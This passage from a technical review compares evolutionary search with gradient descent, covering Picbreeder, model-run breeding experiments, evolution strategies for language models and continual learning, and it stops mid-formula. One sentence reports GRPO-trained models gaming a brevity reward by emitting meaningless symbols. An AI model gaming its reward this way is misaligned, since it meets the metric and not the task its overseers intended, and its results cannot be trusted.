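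The Picbreeder archive contains only pictures that came from people's choices in each generation and that someone thought worth publishing. Fractured networks may have been common among the pictures that nobody chose. We can therefore use the orderly networks in the archive to learn what this kind of selection keeps, but not what mutation and growth usually produce.

People with a target don't seem to do much better than a program with one. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors who arrived wanting a particular picture often found the site frustrating, and that it is virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch by hand. If that is right, people's taste helps only when they are free to change what they are looking for. But Woolley and Stanley are describing their experience of the site, and they don't report how many people tried.

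### Replacing the visitors with models

Earle and colleagues ran a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, chose which pictures to breed. They rebuilt the site's controls and kept its 15 pictures per generation. At the start of a session, a model saw 100 pictures from the shared archive and chose one to continue from, or started from random networks. It then bred pictures for 20 generations and published one with a title. The 20 generations were compulsory because models that could publish at any time did so almost at once. New instances of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings influenced which ones appeared in later sessions.

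Earle and colleagues ran each setting six times. Each run had 2,000 sessions, ten at a time. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their standard model and showed it the current generation and the one before it. They varied how often a random action replaced the model's choice, how many earlier steps they showed the model, and how many different personalities they assigned. Each personality was a line in the instructions describing a trait, such as a fondness for the texture of feathers.

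Other AI models scored the archives. One score measured how closely the pictures matched 1,824 names of common objects, and two more measured how spread out the pictures and their captions were. Higher is better for all three.

| Who chose | Match to objects | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
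| Model, a quarter of breeding steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Model, all breeding steps random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| Model, no view of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Model, view of ten earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With standard settings, the models bred pictures that looked more like real objects than those bred by random choice, but the archive was hardly more varied. They published dozens of near-copies of the same few foxes and fishbones. Some random actions helped them stop repeating themselves, but too many made the pictures less recognisable. Even when every choice during breeding was random and the model decided only where to start and how to rate the results, a few recognisable shapes appeared.

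Giving the models more memory did not steadily increase variety. A model with no memory kept publishing duplicates. When models could see ten earlier steps, several runs filled up with images of soda cans seen from above. Variety recovered when models could see the whole session, but in those runs they were also told to publish something new, so the added memory may not be the cause.

With ten personalities, each kept to its own part of the archive, and one filled its part with plain terracotta patches. With a thousand personalities, the archive came close to the human one on these scores and slightly surpassed it on captions. The scores overstate the archive's quality, though. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the pictures were dense, unreadable patterns that Earle and colleagues suspect the judging models overrated. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, kept returning to mushrooms and did worse than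 its predecessor.

The experiment has two limits as a test of human taste. The models learned from pictures and writing that people made, so their choices already reflect a good deal of human taste. They were also told, "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects," although Earle and colleagues describe the system as having no explicit global objective. That goal is far looser than a target picture, but most of Picbreeder's visitors had no such instruction.

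The only evidence about the networks' inner organisation comes from one skull. Earle and colleagues took a skull-like picture that a smaller Gemini model had bred, varied each weight of its network in turn, and displayed the sweeps that changed the picture most. The changes were fairly smooth and most of the results still resembled skulls, whereas similar sweeps of Kumar and colleagues' trained network had wrecked the picture. However, no weight in the bred network opened the mouth or closed an eye. The new skull is also a different and cruder picture than the original. As Earle and colleagues point out, the comparison with the trained network can't separate the effect of choosing pictures from the effects of evolution and network growth. They did not measure inner order across the archives. We therefore don't know whether the settings that made the pictures more varied also made the networks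 better organised, or whether networks bred by entirely random choices would have looked just as orderly when their weights were varied.

That last comparison matters because if randomly bred networks of the same size also changed smoothly, small size and sparse wiring would be enough to explain much of the order, without invoking anyone's taste.

### Changing one thing at a time

The missing experiment would start from a working Picbreeder and change one feature in each run. Earle and colleagues' system makes this practical because it needs no visitors. They put the cost at roughly $10,000 for a full run with complete memory and about 10,000 pictures, and shorter runs would cost less.

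| Factor | Runs to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | a model free to breed whatever interests it; the same model with one target picture | mutation, growth, the model |
| Growth | tiny starting networks; large, fully connected ones | mutation, instructions, the model |
| Taste | a program that prefers symmetric pictures; one that ignores symmetry | mutation, growth, lack of a target |
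| Way of changing weights | mutation; gradient descent | wiring and the pictures to reproduce |
| Order | the skull's ancestors in sequence; the same pictures shuffled; the skull alone | starting network, method, total training |

Each run would need the same measure of inner order. For symmetry, this could be the correlation between the picture a hidden neuron produces and its left-to-right mirror image, which is 1 for perfect symmetry and about 0 when the halves are unrelated. Averaging this score over all the neurons that aren't just copies, and over many networks per setting, would replace judging a few pictures by eye. Computing it for the output during weight sweeps would show whether the symmetry survives a change. A different test would be needed to find out whether the mouth has a separate control.

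Some factors may work only in combination. For instance, growth might have no effect unless someone also keeps the symmetric pictures. Testing every combination of goal, growth, taste and method, with two versions of each, would take 16 settings.

Comparing the orders in which targets are learned is the easiest place to start, because it doesn't require people to select images. The skull's ancestry is on record, so gradient descent could train a network on each ancestor in turn, starting each stage from the weights of the last. If the final network were symmetric inside, a good sequence of targets would be enough, and neither evolution nor the lack of a goal would be necessary for this skull. If its neurons were still a patchwork, the next run should let the network grow during training.

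## Is evolution more than a slow form of gradient descent?

If mutation and selection only follow the gradient by trial and error, a program that computes the gradient directly should reach the same weights sooner. Evolution's way of changing weights then couldn't explain why the Picbreeder networks were orderly. The cause would have to be how the networks grew, people's choices or the lack of a fixed goal. This argument is strongest for evolution strategies, the method that trained POET's walkers, because their formula estimates a gradient.

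### A slope from random trials

Let f(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ. An evolution strategy doesn't maximise f itself. It maximises the average score of randomly perturbed copies of the network,

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the perturbations. J is a blurred version of f. For a network with a single weight, the average is

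J(θ) = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

where p is a bell curve of width σ centred on θ. Changing θ slides the bell curve along and leaves f alone, so only the slope of p with respect to θ matters, and that slope is p(x)(x − θ)/σ². Writing x as θ + σε turns (x − θ)/σ² into ε/σ, which gives

slope of J = (1/σ) × E[f(θ + σε) ε]

The same holds for each weight of a larger network. Conti and colleagues' formula estimates this average from a limited number of perturbations and uses novelty as the score.

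*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that f doesn't need a slope. Suppose f is 1 when the weight is above zero and 0 otherwise. At θ = −1 the slope of f is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move the weight. With σ = 1, the slope of J there is about 0.24, because some of the perturbed copies land above zero. The two slopes differ less when f is smooth. For f = x³, the slope of f is 3θ² and the slope of J is 3θ² + 3σ², so the difference vanishes as σ shrinks. An evolution strategy with small perturbations therefore estimates the slope of a smooth f, which calculus would give exactly.

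### How little one random direction tells

The estimate takes more computation as networks grow. For a network with n weights, we can choose n perpendicular axes, with one along the direction of the true slope. The squared cosines between any direction and these axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to align with any of the axes, so its squared cosine with the slope is 1/n on average, and its typical cosine is 1/√n.

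Averaging over many perturbations helps because their sideways parts partly cancel. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) implies a typical cosine of about √(N/(N + n − 1)) for N perturbations, if the score is nearly linear over the distance they cover.

| Network | Weights | One perturbation | 30 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evolved skull | 57 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.997 |
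| A network that reads digits | 3,274,634 | 0.00055 | 0.003 | 0.055 |
| A language model | 7 billion | 0.000012 | 0.000065 | 0.0012 |

For a network the size of the skull network, a few dozen trials are enough to estimate the slope fairly well. For the language model, even 10,000 trials give a direction almost at right angles to the true slope. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute slopes, gets the exact slope for a batch of data with a few times the computation needed to run the network once.

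Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured how closely the evolution strategy's gradient estimate matched the exact gradient on the digit reader. With 10,000 perturbed copies per step, the correlation was 3.9 per cent, which was enough to reach 96.99 per cent accuracy after 2,000 steps, against 98.69 per cent for SGD. They then added random noise to SGD until its gradient was equally inaccurate, and its learning curve matched the evolution strategy's almost exactly, down to small fluctuations. From further runs of the noisy SGD, they predicted that the evolution strategy would nearly match ordinary SGD at a correlation of about 20 per cent, which took about 274,000 copies per step to reach.

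This is unusually good evidence for the objection, because two of the three researchers are leading advocates of open-ended evolution. The researchers concluded that evolution strategies make no sense where the exact gradient is available. Their case for the method is based on reinforcement learning, where gradient methods also have to use noisy estimates.

### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

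Evolution strategies combine all their trials into one step, so their link to gradient descent is easy to see. More traditional evolution keeps some mutants and discards the rest. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that a simple version of this also follows the gradient. Their procedure mutates every weight of one network by a small random amount, keeps the mutant if the loss has not risen, and otherwise goes back to the parent.

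Over a short enough distance, any smooth loss looks like a tilted plane, so about half of all mutations lead downhill. The sideways parts of the accepted mutations average out to zero, and the downhill parts don't. For mutations of size σ, the average movement per trial is

−(σ/√(2π)) × (slope ÷ length of slope)

which is gradient descent with a fixed step length. If the rule sometimes also accepts mutants that are slightly worse, the average movement becomes proportional to the slope itself, as in ordinary gradient descent. In both cases, a single run also wanders at random around this average. Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights. When they averaged the weights over many separate runs, they got almost the same network that gradient descent produced from the same starting point.

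The loss that Kumar and colleagues used to train a network on the skull is the kind of fixed function that the theorem's proof requires. Evolving the same network towards the skull, from the same random weights and with small enough mutations, should therefore produce on average the same weights as gradient descent, with the same disorder among the neurons. Only the noise and the amount of computation would differ. Nobody has reported this run, though Kumar and colleagues also expect fracture from evolution of this kind.

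Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic prove a related result in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* for what they call Gillespie-Orr algorithms, after a model from population genetics. These algorithms try random changes, evaluate each one separately and keep the best. If the loss is smooth and not flat at the current point, the best change converges to the step SGD would take as the number of tries grows without limit and the maximum step size shrinks towards zero.

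The limit is very far from practice, though. A formula from Kucharavy and colleagues puts the chance that a random change points within 60 degrees of the slope at about one in 31,000 for a network with 57 weights, and less than one in 10^400 for one with 7,489. In a large network, a real population's best mutant therefore moves mostly at right angles to the slope. It may still improve the score, since any direction less than 90 degrees from the slope does so at first.

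Both proofs leave out most of what makes a search like Picbreeder unusual:

| The proofs assume | In open-ended search |
|---|---|
| a fixed loss | novelty scores change as the archive fills, and Picbreeder's visitors changed their minds about what they wanted |
| small mutations | a new connection in NEAT arrives with a random weight |
| fixed wiring | NEAT adds neurons and connections |
| separate lines of descent | Picbreeder crosses networks, and POET copies walkers between courses |

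Whitelam and colleagues acknowledge that methods that change the wiring, or in which members of a population interact, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. So the equivalence results don't show that Picbreeder was a slow way of doing what SGD does. They also don't show that it was better, because a broken assumption only removes the guarantee that the two methods agree.

The four assumptions also differ in how much they separate evolution from gradient methods. A gradient method can work with a changing score, as Conti and colleagues showed by training a humanoid for novelty. Changes in wiring are harder for it to imitate, because there is no slope with respect to a neuron that doesn't exist yet.

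### Broad peaks and narrow ones

Another reply applies even to evolution strategies with a fixed objective and fixed wiring. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that the blurring matters. Because an evolution strategy maximises the average score of perturbed copies, it should favour weights that still work after small random changes.

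Suppose a network with one weight can reach two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. One has height 1 and width 0.1, and the other has height 0.8 and width 1. A peak of height h and width s has the blurred height

h × s/√(s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.01, the blurred heights are about 0.995 for the narrow peak and 0.8 for the broad one, so the narrow peak is still higher. With σ = 0.5, they are about 0.2 and 0.72, so the broad peak is higher.

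Lehman and colleagues found that large perturbations can help or hurt an evolution strategy in simple two-dimensional landscapes. In one landscape, the search crossed a gap where the score was zero, because some of the perturbed copies landed on the far side. In another, where there was nothing on the far side, it stayed where it was. Gradient descent with momentum, which keeps some of its previous movement, also crossed the gap, but it ran off the edge in the second landscape. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, large perturbations stopped the evolution strategy well short of the top, while gradient descent followed the ridge to the end.

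They then compared three ways of training the same network, with about 167,000 weights, to make a simulated humanoid walk: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm that keeps and mutates its best individuals, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows a gradient. They took ten networks from each method, all scoring around 6,000, and made 1,000 perturbed copies of each with σ = 0.02. A network's robustness was the median score of its copies divided by its own score. The networks from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than the others (p < 0.01), which suggests that the method does more than follow the slope of the reward.

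However, the genetic algorithm produced the least robust networks, even when they were tested with the much smaller mutations (σ = 0.00224) used to evolve them. TRPO's networks were more robust, although they were never randomly perturbed in training. Robustness therefore comes from averaging over perturbed copies, not from mutation and selection in general. The genetic algorithm also needed about 62.5 million simulated walks, compared with one million for the evolution strategy.

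Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, replied that the distinction between the two methods fades in large networks. Finite differences is the standard way to estimate a slope, by changing the weights slightly and measuring how much the score changes. When a network has many weights, random perturbations have nearly the same length, about σ√n, where n is the number of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. Raisbeck and colleagues proved that the evolution strategies estimate then converges to the finite-difference estimate. They suspect that evolution strategies succeed because they approximate the ordinary gradient.

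The proof is sound, but it doesn't remove the preference for broad peaks. It shows that finite differences with equally large steps would share that preference, and Raisbeck and colleagues accept that the common estimate matches the true slope only when σ is small. In the humanoid experiment σ was only 0.02, but with about 167,000 parameters the perturbations were roughly 8.2 units long (0.02 × √167,000).

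One weakness of the humanoid test was that its perturbations had a fixed size, so they did more harm to networks with small weights. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) scaled the perturbations to the weights of each layer and measured how large they had to be before half of the perturbed copies failed at the task. Evolution strategies tolerated larger perturbations than PPO in every setting where they made the comparison, so the effect doesn't depend on the size of the weights. This tolerance is a disadvantage where good solutions are finely tuned. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the reinforcement learning methods scored higher than either kind of evolution.

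### Does SGD look for broad peaks too?

Gradient descent may have a similar tendency. A popular hypothesis holds that the noise from SGD's sampling of the data drives it out of sharp valleys in the loss and into flat ones. Flat valleys correspond to broad peaks, and the hypothesis's supporters think solutions found there generalise better. Kucharavy and colleagues report both experimental support for the hypothesis and counterexamples.

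One difficulty is that flatness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. The formula b × max(ax, 0) gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but adding 0.1 to b raises the output by a tenth in the first case and doubles it in the second. If SGD does favour flat valleys, it differs from an evolution strategy in degree and in mechanism, since SGD's noise comes from the data and an evolution strategy's noise comes from deliberate changes to the weights.

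Neither tendency necessarily produces orderly networks. The earlier small network that computes |x| through one shared route and two separate ones can be perfectly accurate with any mixture of the routes. Perturbing its three weights independently raises the average loss by 20σ² whichever mixture it uses, so an evolution strategy would not favor the shared route any more than gradient descent does.

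Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy in how a network recognises features than with how well it generalises. If so, a network could be robust because it does the same job in several places, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues call fracture. A network may also survive random changes without having useful controls, such as a change that opens a mouth in the image it produces.

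### From games to language models

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could rival gradient-based reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated robots. Their networks had over a million weights, a size for which the figures on random directions had long seemed to rule out evolution. Their released code used 10,000 perturbed copies of the network per step. The method was easy to run on many computers at once, because they needed to exchange only scores and the random seeds that generated the perturbations. In the same year Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues, including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, showed that a simple genetic algorithm could compete on some Atari games, with networks of about four million weights.

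In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers. They compared the results with those of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

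| Method | Average gain in accuracy on Countdown |
|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 36.4 points |
| GRPO | about 21 points |
| PPO | 17.9 points |

All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The smallest model reached 14.4 per cent with the evolution strategy and 0.3 per cent with either of the other methods. When the researchers rewarded models for short answers, those trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output meaningless symbols unless they were also penalised for straying from the original model. Those trained with the evolution strategy did not. These are strong results, but they come from one kind of puzzle and one test of brevity.

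Sarkar and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for each trial by multiplying two thin random matrices instead of drawing a separate random number for every weight in a matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this can replace 16.8 million random numbers with 8,192. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) report in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the sampling variance at that width. They tested an improved version on models of up to 14 billion weights.

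Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using populations of up to 1,048,576 and only whole-number arithmetic. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model trained with backpropagation. This shows that evolution can train a language model without starting from weights that gradient descent produced, but not that evolution is the better trainer, because the two models had different designs. On Countdown, their method was competitive with GRPO.

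### Why 30 copies can be enough

Evolution can improve a model by testing only thirty random directions among seven billion, even though so few should reveal almost nothing about the slope. Dailey and colleagues, a group that shares several members with Qiu's, calculated that for every unit the model moves in the useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in useless ones. The model still improves because most of those useless directions hardly affect its answers. Once the population is large enough for this extra movement to do little harm, adding more copies brings little further gain.

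They also found that for much of a run on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 copies did worse than their parent model, yet the parent kept improving. This can happen because the update compares the copies only with one another. If the parent solves 60 per cent of the puzzles and three copies solve 50, 48 and 46 per cent, the update moves the parent towards the first copy's perturbation and away from the third's. The resulting step is much less damaging than the perturbations used to find it. Smaller perturbations did produce some copies that beat the parent, but the model learned more slowly because small irregularities in the score obscured the differences between directions.

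Dailey and colleagues see this method as a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent. But based on their own mathematics, it looks closer to gradient descent than to natural selection, because the useful part of each step points along the slope on average and no offspring survives. When they moved the model only towards the best of the 30 copies, by the same distance as a normal update, it improved less than when they used the weighted average.

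Others have found small populations less reliable. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights depended less on the number of copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures to the way programs rescale the scores. With two copies, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, however much the copies differ. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for language models because the useful part of each step is so small. It recommends searching a much smaller space that already contains directions relevant to the task. The successful runs are evidence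 against a general failure, but they don't show that 30 copies are enough for every task or reward.

All of these language-model runs maximised a fixed objective, such as the share of puzzles solved or the accuracy of the next prediction. They are good evidence that evolution can optimise large networks, but they didn't test whether searching without a goal would improve them. The networks' wiring also stayed fixed, so they lacked the gradual growth that may have helped Picbreeder's networks stay symmetric.

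A large difference in weights also does not show that evolution organised a model differently. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared models trained with evolution strategies and with GRPO. Dailey and colleagues report that the evolved models' weights moved a total distance within a few per cent of what a random walk would produce. Most of that distance is drift in directions that barely affect the model's answers.

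## Are orderly networks easier to change and extend?

If two networks behave identically, their organisation starts to matter when something changes, for example when they are mutated, trained further or given a new task. Kumar and colleagues expect orderly networks to do better in these cases.

### Channelling mutations

Evolvability is the capacity to produce useful variation when mutated. One source is canalization, in which development or wiring makes mutations more likely to produce some kinds of change and suppresses others. For example, leg length varies a lot between people, but one person's legs rarely differ much because most genetic changes affect both.

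Suppose a body has ten parts that must match in length, and a mutation makes a gene's value one unit larger or smaller with equal chance. If one gene sets the length of all ten parts, half of the mutated offspring will have every part one unit longer. If each part has its own gene and all ten mutate, only one offspring in 1,024 will. A lineage with the shared gene therefore adapts much faster when conditions favour a longer or shorter body, though this ability is of little use if the best length never changes.

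Evolution can therefore favour canalization without foresight, as long as some demands stay the same (matching parts) while others keep changing (length). Canalization is common in nature, but computer simulations of evolution have rarely produced it. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) looked for it on Picbreeder in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*. Kumar and colleagues rely on this study, in print since 2018, for how common meaningful controls are.

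### Thirteen labelled networks

Huizinga and his colleagues started with a picture titled "Spotlight Casting Shadow", because its object, shadow and spotlight are easy to tell apart. They added the 12 pictures that visitors had branched from most often. In each network, they varied one connection weight at a time from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and recorded what changed in the picture. They ignored background changes that appeared only far from the evolved weight, usually a full unit or more away, because they wanted to know what small mutations do.

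All 13 networks had canalized some kinds of change. In the spotlight picture, one connection resizes only the object and another only the shadow, while others move or resize the spotlight. Some connections make the object and its shadow grow together, as if the object cast the shadow. One group of connections shapes the object and shadow together and feeds two smaller groups that handle them separately. No group handles only the object and the spotlight, so no connection changes those two without also changing the shadow.

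The paper doesn't report what share of all connections control a single meaningful feature, only that the number and quality of these controls varied from picture to picture. The sample is also biased towards finding them, since users are likely to branch more often from pictures that vary well. In the network for a picture titled "Dolphin", most connections change the eye, the snout, the head and the water all at once. So breeding on Picbreeder can also produce an entangled network, and drawing with a CPPN doesn't guarantee separate controls.

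The labels depend on human judgement, so Huizinga and colleagues checked them by paying online workers who didn't know the hypothesis to label the spotlight network. The workers' labels were similar. The check covered only one network because collecting enough labels was expensive.

### The whole archive against random growth

Labelling thousands of networks by hand was impractical, so the researchers measured the wiring of the rest of the archive automatically, using modularity and hierarchy. Modularity was the Q score that Clune and colleagues used in the retina experiments. Hierarchy is high when a few neurons influence many others and most neurons influence only a few.

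They compared each of 9,585 Picbreeder networks with ten randomly grown ones. Each random network started from the real network's published parent, or from a minimal network if it had none, and they added neurons and connections at random until it was as large as the real one. Any consistent difference between the real and random networks should then come from what people selected on the way from parent to child.

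| Measure | Median excess over random growth | Correlation with number of direct descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.0039 | 0.026 |
| Hierarchy | 0.00018 | 0.037 |

All four figures are statistically significant but tiny. By comparison, adding a wiring penalty in the retina experiments raised median modularity by 0.24. The correlations account for about 0.07 and 0.14 per cent of the variation in how many descendants a picture had. That count is noisy, because a picture on the site's front page attracted more branching regardless of its network.

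The excess is small partly because the random networks inherit everything in the published parent, including whatever structure earlier visitors had selected, so the comparison measures only the latest step of selection. Small differences could add up over a long line of descent, but these figures don't show whether they do.

Wiring is also a poor proxy for canalization. Some networks with low modularity and hierarchy had useful controls, and the modules that the program found often did not match the labelled ones. More importantly, the study included no networks trained by gradient descent or evolved towards a target. It shows that popular Picbreeder networks have useful controls, but not that breeding without a goal produces more of them than other methods do.

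### How visitors could select what they cannot see

Picbreeder's visitors never saw the networks, but Huizinga and colleagues argue that they still favoured those with good controls, because people who look for interesting changes preserve mutations with large, coordinated effects. A visitor may be drawn to a keyhole that grows as a whole, but probably not to a few stray pixels or a picture that dissolves into noise. A search for a fixed target accumulates small, local adjustments instead, so changing a whole feature then takes many mutations at once.

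Visitors also tend to abandon networks whose offspring disappoint them, so networks that produce appealing variations should leave more descendants. Because the next visitor will probably want something different, a network that can change in several sensible ways keeps its advantage.

Individual lines of descent fit this account. NEAT's innovation numbers allow a single connection to be traced through them. In a picture titled "Doorknob", one connection controls only the keyhole. In the spotlight picture, 61 generations later, the same connection controls the size of the object, and after another 35 generations it controls the figure of a standing man. A face-like pattern in one hidden neuron also survived in the networks of many different faces. Useful controls could therefore accumulate even if new ones rarely appear. But these are a few chosen histories, and the archive-wide correlations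 add little support.

Huizinga and colleagues suggest that open-ended search may be necessary for evolvability to evolve, but two simpler models they describe make this doubtful. Draghi and Wagner evolved pairs of arrows that had to reach a target point when added together, with mutations changing an arrow's length much more often than its angle. The arrows ended up at arbitrary angles when the target stayed still, but nearly perpendicular when it moved often, so that changes in length alone could reach any new target. In a model by Kouvaris and colleagues, insects evolved so that mutations added or removed whole wings instead of fragments, provided that the environment cycled between a few goals at the right rate. Both models had explicit objectives, and changing the objective was enough to produce a basic form of canalization, though only in very simple systems.

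### Mutating well and retraining well

Most people who want to extend a neural network train it further instead of mutating it. A network that responds well to changes in single weights may not respond equally well to training. Suppose two weights, a and b, determine the size of an apple and the angle of its stem. Three networks, each organised differently, start with a size of 2 and an angle of 1. The table shows the effect of raising a by 1, and the effect of using gradient descent to train only the size until it reaches 3.

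| Organisation | After raising a by 1 | After training the size to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| size = a, angle = b | size 3, angle 1 | size 3, angle 1 |
| size = a + b, angle = a | size 3, angle 2 | size 3, angle 1.5 |
| size = a + b, angle = a − b | size 3, angle 2 | size 3, angle 1 |

When the size is a + b, gradient descent increases it by raising both weights equally. This also changes the stem's angle if the angle is a, but not if it is a − b, because the two increases then cancel. A weight sweep would show the same entanglement in both networks, even though training for a larger size changes the angle in only one of them. Evidence from single-weight changes therefore doesn't settle how a network will respond to gradient descent.

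The unwanted change in the stem is a small example of catastrophic forgetting, which *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yildiz and colleagues, 2025) defines as the tendency of neural networks to overwrite existing knowledge when they learn a new task. Keeping independent concepts apart should reduce forgetting. Representing a concept only once can help or hurt, as in the earlier |x| example.

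Lehman and Stanley have announced a paper directly on this subject, *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*, which Sheppard and colleagues list as a forthcoming technical report.

There is already some evidence that separation helps when people design it in. The 2023 version of *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio et al.) reports that all the major types of continual learning method eventually broke down on a long series of simple shape-recognition tasks. The paper's alternative stores what is specific to each shape separately from general knowledge of how shapes can be transformed, and it kept learning over hundreds of tasks. The researchers chose that division themselves and used no evolution, so the result supports the value of separating the two kinds of knowledge, but not the claim that open-ended search is needed to achieve it.

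### When a task builds on the last one

In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) tested whether different methods could master a hard task by starting with easier ones. The first task was parity, in which a network must report whether an odd number of its input bits are 1. The network started with two bits and received another each time it answered every case correctly, up to six. The second task required a network to perform a growing set of logical operations. In the third, a simple robot had to pass seven markers in a maze in the right order.

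The evolutionary methods included NEAT and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which weights tend to work well when changed together. HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to set the weights of another network. PPO was the main reinforcement learning method. Each method had ten runs per task.

| Task | NEAT | CMA-ES | HyperNEAT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, two to six bits | all levels | all levels | early progress only | first level |
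| Logical operations, nine levels | stopped at level five | all levels | early progress only | first level |
| Maze, seven markers | about five | about three | about three | one |

PPO failed on parity because it struggled to move from one level to the next, not because the final problem was too hard. When it started with six bits, it solved the task perfectly, while NEAT did slightly worse than it had with the easier levels first. In the maze, telling PPO which marker to aim for didn't help.

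Evolution lost some of its advantage when a four-legged robot replaced the simple one. NEAT also got no further than the first marker. MAP-Elites explored the whole maze but scored poorly because it didn't pass the markers in order. This suggests that variety isn't a general remedy, since the same kind of exploration solved a version of the maze in which only reaching the end mattered.

HyperNEAT's poor results weaken the case for a simple link between regularity and adaptability. Its CPPN tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns of weights, yet it built on earlier solutions less well than NEAT, which changes each connection directly. A regular pattern may be hard to modify in one place without disturbing the rest. However, the researchers measured the networks' performance but not their internal organisation. Parity can be solved by connecting copies of a two-bit circuit, but they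 didn't check whether the evolved networks did this. They also note that they left out reinforcement learning methods designed for transfer.

### Learning without forgetting

In October 2026, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues filled part of that gap with a larger comparison. They tested an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm against PPO, three variants of PPO designed for changing tasks, and a version that trains a population of PPO learners. The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to more than a million. Each run had 20 tasks in a row, which were either all different or alternated between two. Between tasks, the researchers shifted what the agent observed, altered the physics or the level, or reversed the effect of its actions. The agents were not told when the task changed.

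A method's overall score was

performance after training on each task − performance lost on it by the end of the run

so a method had to learn new tasks and also retain old ones. In eight of 18 settings, the evolution strategy had the best score and significantly beat every reinforcement learning method. No reinforcement learning method significantly beat both evolutionary ones in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten settings, but forgot more than the evolution strategy in all 18.

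On two tasks with reversed actions, however, the evolution strategy learned one arrangement and never adapted to the other. Reinforcement learning also did better on HalfCheetah, even when the task never changed.

To explain the results, the researchers counted how many randomly perturbed copies of each network could solve both the current task and the next one. Methods with more such copies generally had better overall scores. This makes sense, because a network close to solving both tasks needs little change when the task switches. But this is a correlation, and similar tasks would also produce both more of these copies and less forgetting.

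They also counted dormant neurons, which are almost inactive for every input. These kept accumulating in PPO's networks as the tasks changed, but not in the evolved networks. Neither measurement shows whether a network represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. Tolerance of random changes is also only part of canalization, because an evolvable network has to resist some changes while allowing others.

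Adaptability may come from a population of networks rather than from any single one. Rewarding the genetic algorithm for novel behaviour helped it on DeepSea, an exploration task with only one rewarded path. After the actions needed to follow that path changed, the population found it again in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent without the novelty reward. The population adapted better because it contained many different networks, one of which might suit the new task. Averaging the weights of networks that solved different tasks produced a network that solved none of them.

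According to Nisioti and colleagues, the evidence is inconclusive on whether language models forget less when trained with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning. In one of the studies they cite, Abdi and colleagues (2026) report catastrophic forgetting with evolution strategies.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

In all these tests, an experimenter planned the changes. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) consider unplanned changes in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They argue that machine learning neglects Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that can't be quantified. They say biological evolution has produced organisms that cope with it, such as invasive species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered.

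Their main target is the way reinforcement learning states its problem. In simplified form, training maximises an average over situations,

p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + p₃R₃ + …

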